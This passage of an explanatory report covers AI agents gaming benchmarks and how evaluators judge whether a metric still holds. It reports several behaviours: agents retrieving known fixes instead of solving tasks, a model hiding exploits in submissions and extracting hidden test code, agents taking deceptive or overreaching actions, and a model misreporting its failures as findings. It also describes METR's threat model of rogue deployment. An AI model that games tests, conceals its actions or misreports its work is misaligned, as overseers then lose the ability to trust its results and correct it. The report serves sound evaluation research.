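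The check on honest solutions is essential. When Zeng and colleagues removed all such checks, the honest pass rate fell to 71.2 percent. One patch accepted all 11 stored solutions but failed to pass a necessary file to the verifier, so it would have rejected a new solution. A fresh attempt revealed the problem. Zhong and colleagues had a more serious failure on KernelBench, a benchmark for speeding up programs on graphics chips. To save time, they checked patches against a single reference solution, and their final verifier rejected every honest attempt in the test. They had to relax some of its defences before they could use it.

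Hardening can't fix every task. Zhong and colleagues describe one that asks an agent to erase a file so that nobody can recover it. From inside the test environment, the verifier can't distinguish this from ordinary deletion, so the task needs a different environment. The loop also finds only exploits that its attacking model can discover, so Zhong and colleagues suggest updating that model periodically to keep up with new generations of agents. Luo and colleagues report that Xiaomi already uses a dedicated attacking agent to search its training environments for known and new leaks.

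### Outside reviews of AI developers

A benchmark review can't show how a company trains its models or monitors them internally. METR tried to cover more of this in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May and described in its *Progress Report* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some private information. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation.

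Gaming was part of the evidence for this broader question. METR gathered incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests, then rated how far the agents exceeded their instructions and how much they tried to conceal. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to complete it. METR considers periodic reviews of whole companies more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. A review at release would come too late for a case like the Hugging Face attack, in which one of the models was an internal prototype.

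Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026. The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also describes a review process before internal deployment. Among the limitations, it lists the possibility that capabilities and propensities "change suddenly with scale", which is a good reason not to rely on the twice-yearly reports alone.

Outside reviews of these reports take time. The August report covered models as of July 15. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which gives METR's assessment, was published on October 20, more than three months later. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which the report didn't cover. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. A conclusion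 that rests on limited capabilities needs a new review whenever capabilities grow, even if none is scheduled.

That review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't, and it redacted nothing. A second review had much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public couldn't see it.

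These reviews can still change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and released an original and an updated version of its review. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

Having evaluators inside the company could shorten the delays. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to employees' and would publish its own risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

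Most of these reviews concern catastrophic risk, with gaming as one source of evidence at most.

| Review | Timing | Does it examine gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Periodic | Yes, as evidence of how agents behave |
| METR's October review of misalignment risk | After a company report | Not directly; it assesses the risk of catastrophic harm |
| METR's reviews of automated research | After a company report | No, they assess general risk |
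| Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents | After an event | Only in part; it looked for unauthorised access during tests |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Continuing | They could, depending on their agreed scope |

A general review can also use evidence about gaming from tests that weren't run for the review. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it drew on its earlier tests of how long a software task the model could complete. Those tests informed its impression of how readily recent Anthropic models cheat.

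Evaluators need more than access to tell whether that readiness is changing. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that they also need expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reports. Evaluators inside a company are well placed to repeat a gaming test on each new model, because they can start before release and see which openings the company's engineers have closed since the last review.

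## How can one tell that a metric is no longer adequate?

Every metric has some error, but it is adequate for a decision as long as its likely error is too small to change that decision. The same metric can therefore be adequate for one decision but not for another. It can also become inadequate without any change to the test if a new model games it more than earlier models did.

Suppose model 1 scores 80 percent on a coding benchmark and model 2 scores 70 percent, and gaming inflates both scores by 15 points. A buyer who just wants the better model still chooses correctly, because model 1 really solves 65 percent of the tasks and model 2 solves 55 percent. A buyer who needs a model that solves at least 75 percent will wrongly accept model 1. If only model 1 games the benchmark, both buyers go wrong, because it solves 65 percent and model 2 solves 70 percent. With M for a score and e for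 the error in it, the two conditions for a correct choice are:

Model 1 is really better than model 2: M₁ − M₂ > e₁ − e₂

Model 1 really meets a standard c: M₁ − e₁ ≥ c

An error that both models share cancels out when someone compares them, but not when someone holds either of them to a fixed standard.

METR's time horizon is adequate for judging the speed of progress but much less adequate for deciding whether a model can handle a ten-hour task. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time people need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between people,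 would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so the true value behind an estimate of 10 hours could be about 4 or 23 hours.

Even the ratio between two time horizons can mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 models, that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

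The acceptable chance of a wrong choice depends on how bad the consequences would be. A team picking a coding assistant for a month might accept a one-in-five chance of being wrong, but a company deciding that a model is too weak to help with cyberattacks should not.

### When a high score is honest

A metric is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the metric cannot be used to distinguish them. Either gaming or real ability can cause this. Real ability seems to be the cause for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI's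 *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98 percent.

The high score alone doesn't prove that the work was honest, especially since GPT-6 Astra cheated in most of the mathematical research runs in CheatBench. Better evidence comes from problems that have no answer to copy. GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems before its release. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, then tested models on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3 percent), and four other models solved none.

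A metric can be uninformative at the bottom of its scale as well as at the top. This harder test leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it can't yet rank the models either, because a lead of two problems to none could easily be luck, and the four models at zero may differ a great deal in ability.

Tier 4 is still adequate for checking whether a new model can do mathematics of that difficulty, but no longer for choosing between two models that both score near 98 percent. When models reach such scores by solving the problems rather than by gaming the metric, the remedy is to use harder problems, and stricter verifiers would change little.

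Gaming tends to raise one score without raising related ones. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run at the AI company Poolside in which a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20 percent over a weekend. The new score of about 64 percent would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they traced the gain to project histories that nobody had removed from the tasks.

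Third, the model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model that recalls a fix from training may do nothing improper during the test, so a reviewer reading the transcript might find no exploit even though the score overstates how well the model would do on a new problem. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place.

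### Cursor's audit and the integrity gap

SWE-Bench Pro soon had problems of its own. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from passing 23.3 percent of its public tasks to 80.3 percent in eight months. An evaluator can find out how much of such a score is real by measuring the integrity gap, the share of passes that the agent didn't earn.

Cursor did something close to this in June 2026, when it had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor was given the task and the transcript but not the result, so it couldn't treat passes more harshly than failures. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that, in 63 percent of the successful attempts, the auditor judged that the agent had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

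Applied to a pass rate of 80 percent, that share gives:

earned passes = 80% × (1 − 0.63) ≈ 30%

Out of 100 tasks, the agent would fail 20, pass 50 with a retrieved fix and pass 30 through its own work.

A model that passes only 30 percent of the tasks without retrieving the fix may still be able to solve many of the others. Cursor reran the benchmark after deleting the project history and blocking internet access except to approved sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0. If retrieved fixes made up 63 percent of Opus 4.8's original passes, they accounted for about 55 points of its score, but it lost only 14. Assuming that it still passed the tasks it had originally solved itself, it must also have solved about three-quarters of those for which it had retrieved the fix.

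The integrity gap measures how much of a score lacks evidence, and the sealed rerun measures how much of it depends on the leak. The rerun is the better test of what the model can do, while the audit is the better test of whether it does the work it was asked to do.

Neither figure is exact. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor. The sealed score may be too high, because the model may have memorized some fixes during training, or too low, because blocking the internet also removes access to documentation that an honest programmer would consult. Jain also found that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when instructed to work without stopping.

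Cursor repeated the comparison with 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages. The table shows five of the combinations.

| Model and effort | Standard score | Sealed score | Standard rank | Sealed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 3 | 3 |
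| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 11 | 13 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

The standard score correctly identifies the best model, but it ranks Composer 2.5 above Opus 4.6, while the sealed score ranks Composer 2.5 below. The standard score also exaggerates progress, since Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points on the standard score but by 6 on the sealed score. Chance could reorder models with nearly equal scores, but it is unlikely to explain why Composer 2.5 lost 7.5 points while Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing.

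For Opus 4.6, the standard benchmark was adequate for most purposes, with an error of less than one point. Two versions later, the error on the same tasks was about nine points, so a correction measured on an old model can't be applied to its successor. The error didn't grow in every family, however: GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points at its "xhigh" setting and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4.

A separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro also lowered scores sharply. According to Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), researchers at three Chinese institutions closed four kinds of leak, and one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points.

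### Counting suspect passes in different ways

Evaluators can often test a metric without rerunning anything. They recalculate it with the suspect passes counted as failures, then as successes, and then left out. If the choice stays the same each time, they needn't settle which treatment is right. In this invented example it doesn't:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest passes | 60 | 70 |
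| Suspect passes | 20 | 0 |
| Failures | 20 | 30 |
| Score with suspect passes as failures | 60% | 70% |
| Score with suspect passes as successes | 80% | 70% |
| Score with suspect passes left out | 75% | 70% |

METR ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under all three treatments:

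| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, so the model's rank depends on which counting rule is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

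METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do and produces an estimate well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating the task length at which a strong model succeeds half the time. Excluding them also assumes that the model would have done about as well on the missing tasks as on others of the same length. If the model cheats mainly where honest work is hardest, as agents did in Thaman's benchmark, the resulting estimate is too high.

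Counting cheating as failure can instead underestimate the model, because it treats every task the model cheated on as one it couldn't do. Cursor's sealed rerun suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong, so 11.3 hours may well be too low. The rule is still a sensible default for developers who want to discourage cheating, but safety evaluators who need to know the most a model could do should be wary of it.

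METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. It concluded that the model could not, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested abilities not far beyond those of other leading models. The model may have gamed some of those benchmarks too, but that would have raised its scores and so could not easily have hidden an extraordinary ability. A metric with an error in a known direction can remain adequate for a decision if correcting the error would only strengthen the case for that decision.

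### Agents that do no work, and tests that agents can't see

An evaluator can also run an agent that makes no real attempt. It might submit an empty file, the same answer every time, or a stock paragraph that sounds like a finished report. Its score is the true starting point of the scale. If it passes 40 percent of the tasks and a real agent passes 60 percent, the real agent has achieved only a third of what was left to achieve:

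(60 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 33%

The calculation assumes that the real agent would also get that 40 percent without doing any work. A baseline of 25 percent is normal on a multiple-choice exam with four options, because guessing earns that much on average. But if an agent that does nothing scores well above chance, the verifier is accepting empty work, and a difference in score between two real agents may reflect how often each submits empty work.

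Running an agent that has been told to cheat is a tougher test of a benchmark. BenchJack scored near-perfectly on nine of ten benchmarks, which shows that few would pass. If a benchmark fails, the next step is to audit transcripts. A benchmark used as a training reward needs a stricter standard than one used only for comparison, because training can make a rare exploit common.

Held-out tests, like those in SpecBench, provide another check. When a model's visible score rises and its held-out score doesn't, the visible score has stopped measuring progress, whatever the cause. Two models can still be compared by their visible scores if the gap between visible and held-out scores is the same size in both. If the gaps differ, the evaluator should compare the held-out scores instead.

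Held-out tests only check what their designers thought to include. METR (2025) examined agent-written code that had passed all the human-written tests for real software projects. The code still needed an average of 26 minutes of work, and always at least 15, before a project could accept it. The original developers had spent 1.3 hours on average, so about a third of the work remained. METR calls these times very rough, subjective estimates. If they are right, each passing attempt saves at most 52 minutes on average, before subtracting review time. The test results could be adequate for comparing how well two agents write the core of a program and still greatly overstate the labour they save.

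### Does the metric still predict results in real work?

Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on work that its own staff do. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded their work by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

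A task with a score of 65 percent is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it. The missing 35 percent can also be the most important part. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who saw only the average score might think a person could quickly finish the rest, even though the main finding was wrong.

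In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 performed similarly on both the index and the office tasks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives their index scores as 166 and 164. In November, the two measures gave different results for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record index score of 174 for Fable 5.2, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on Epoch's own tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees.

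For an organisation with work like Epoch's, the index was therefore inadequate for choosing between the two models. This isn't evidence that either model gamed its benchmarks, because an index can average away differences that matter to a buyer even when there is no gaming. Lee found such a difference between the earlier pair. GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics, at 170, and Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164, so a mathematician should have chosen GPT-6 Astra and a programmer should have chosen Fable 5.1.

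The 17-point gap is also somewhat uncertain, because Epoch has few tasks. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, an average over 11 tasks would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 17 points. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164 on the index, but the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166, so a two-point lead on the index means little.

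METR has found a similar divide between work that a program can check and work that requires judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A metric built only from tasks with automatic checks could therefore be adequate for forecasting progress in coding but poor at predicting when AI will be able to direct research.

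This test has to be repeated for each generation of agents, since training can improve the checkable part of a job faster than the rest. The most useful sign of trouble is a change in how benchmark scores relate to real work. If a 10-point gain used to bring a noticeable improvement in real work and no longer does, people should stop using the benchmark to predict that improvement.

### When judges differ more than the models

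When work can't be checked automatically, the metric can be no more reliable than the judges who grade it. An evaluator can have two judges grade the same sample of work from two models, then compare the gap between the models under each judge. Suppose the first judge gives the models 72 and 68 percent, and the second gives them 66 and 69. The first model leads by 4 points or trails by 3, depending on the judge, so the results don't support a ranking.

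Random mistakes partly cancel out over many tasks, but they also shrink real differences. A judge that mislabels 10 percent of both good and bad work will shrink a true lead of 10 points to 8. A consistent bias toward strictness or leniency doesn't cancel out within one score. Two members of Luo and colleagues' team labelled the same 39 passes, and the stricter rater called 97 percent unearned while the more lenient one called 85 percent unearned. If each had audited a different model, a 12-point difference between the models' integrity gaps could have come entirely from the raters. Using the same judge for both models removes most of this problem, provided the judge treats them alike.

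AI judges may not reveal that a metric is no longer adequate. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. AI judges may also lack the skill to check what they are grading. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D image by GPT-5.5 that a judge could expose only by opening the 3D project and inspecting its shapes. A judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do this. The paper also notes that on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, the automatic grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another.

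That 5-point shortfall counts disagreements on individual pieces of work, many of which may cancel out, so it isn't a margin of error for a model's score. It still means an evaluator should have experts regrade a sample before relying on a small lead.

### Keep, correct, repair or retire

Outsiders often lack the information to apply these tests. In October 2026, Epoch announced new reviews of eight benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that it graded one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because too little information was available. Anyone who relies on a benchmark like those four should first ask its publisher for transcripts, or at least a description of what the agents could access.

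With enough information, the tests lead to one of four decisions.

| Decision | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The choice is the same however evaluators count suspect passes, and an agent that does no work scores no better than chance | Tier 4, for checking that a model can do mathematics of that difficulty, if the no-work test also comes out clean |
| Report with a correction | The raw score would mislead, but every plausible corrected score supports the same choice | The gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, at 6 points instead of 15 |
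| Repair | Plausible corrections support different choices, and evaluators can close the opening without blocking honest work | The original SWE-Bench Pro |
| Retire | The best models are near the maximum, the answers are in their training data, repairs have failed, or the metric no longer predicts the work it stands for | SWE-bench Verified, and Tier 4 for ranking the best models |

Each decision applies to only one use, so Tier 4 appears twice. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon does not fit neatly in any row because the problem is with one model's results. METR published all three estimates and declined to endorse any of them.

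Some of the thresholds behind these decisions come from published practice, and others are a matter of judgement.

| Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|
| Count detected cheating as failure by default | METR's standard method |
| Don't rely on estimates beyond the range the tasks can measure | METR's treatment of the 270-hour figure |
| Return a repaired task to use only if the old exploit fails, fresh attempts don't reach the answer and at least one passes honestly | Luo and colleagues |
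| Hand over a task only when the output meets the whole rubric | Hong and colleagues |
| Stop using a benchmark to rank models once several of them score above 95 percent | Judgement, although Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated with the top score at about 98 percent |
| Don't rank two models if the likely error is more than half the lead | Judgement, to allow for an error estimate that is itself too low by a factor of two |
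| Make at least 20 fresh attempts on a repaired task | Judgement, based on a one-in-seven chance of finding a remaining route |
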